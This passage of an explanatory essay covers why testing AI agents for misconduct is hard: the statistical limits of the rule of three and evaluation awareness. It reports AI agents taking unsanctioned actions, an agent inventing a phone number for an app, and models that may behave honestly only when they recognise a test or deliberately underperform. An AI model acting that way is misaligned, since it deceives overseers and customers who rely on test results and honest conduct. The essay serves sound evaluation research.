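According to the *rule of three*, if *n* independent runs contain no misconduct, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 runs with no misconduct, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, and at $1,000 a run the test would cost $300,000. At that rate, a company whose agent then did a million similar tasks could expect about 10,000 incidents.

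The rule also assumes that the runs resemble the work the agent will do later. Three hundred clean submissions to the App Store would be weak evidence that the same agent would follow employment law as a shop manager.

Some misconduct is common enough to show up in a much smaller sample. In August 2026, AISI reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with live internet access. But if an agent does something harmful once in 100,000 tasks, a tester who watches 300 runs has a 99.7% chance of seeing nothing wrong, while a million customer tasks would produce about ten cases. Wide deployment therefore reveals behaviour that no affordable test is likely to find. Customers also make requests that testers didn't think of, as Anthropic's employees did with the onions.

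### When a system recognises the test

Conduct is also harder to measure because a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently. Kapoor and colleagues cite such findings from Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems.

Awareness of being tested is a smaller problem for measuring capability, because knowing about a test doesn't give an agent the ability to pass it. The app is in the App Store whether or not the agent knew that researchers were watching. Kapoor and colleagues told the agent about the test partly for this reason, and partly because they expect concealment to fail more often as models improve. The first reason applies only to successes, since a model that recognised a test could deliberately do badly.

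Good results in a test of conduct can be misleading. If an agent behaves honestly because it has recognised the test, the result provides little evidence about what it would do elsewhere. More runs don't solve this, because the agent may recognise all of them. The rule of three would then give an upper limit only on the rate of misconduct under observation, and the rate in ordinary use could be much higher.

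Knowing about a test can also make an agent behave worse. If the agent in the app experiment invented the phone number to avoid asking for help, it did so because of how the researchers had said they would judge it. In that case, the invention is evidence of how the agent behaves when someone penalises questions, as many employers do, but weaker evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

A live setting makes a test harder to recognise, but it doesn't remove every clue. Anthropic had told its first shopkeeper agent that it was communicating by email, and the agent discovered that it was using Slack. Work for real customers contains fewer such clues because most of it isn't a test, but misconduct in that work comes to light only if somebody notices it. Apple's reviewers approved the app with the false phone number, which the researchers found only when they went back through the logs.
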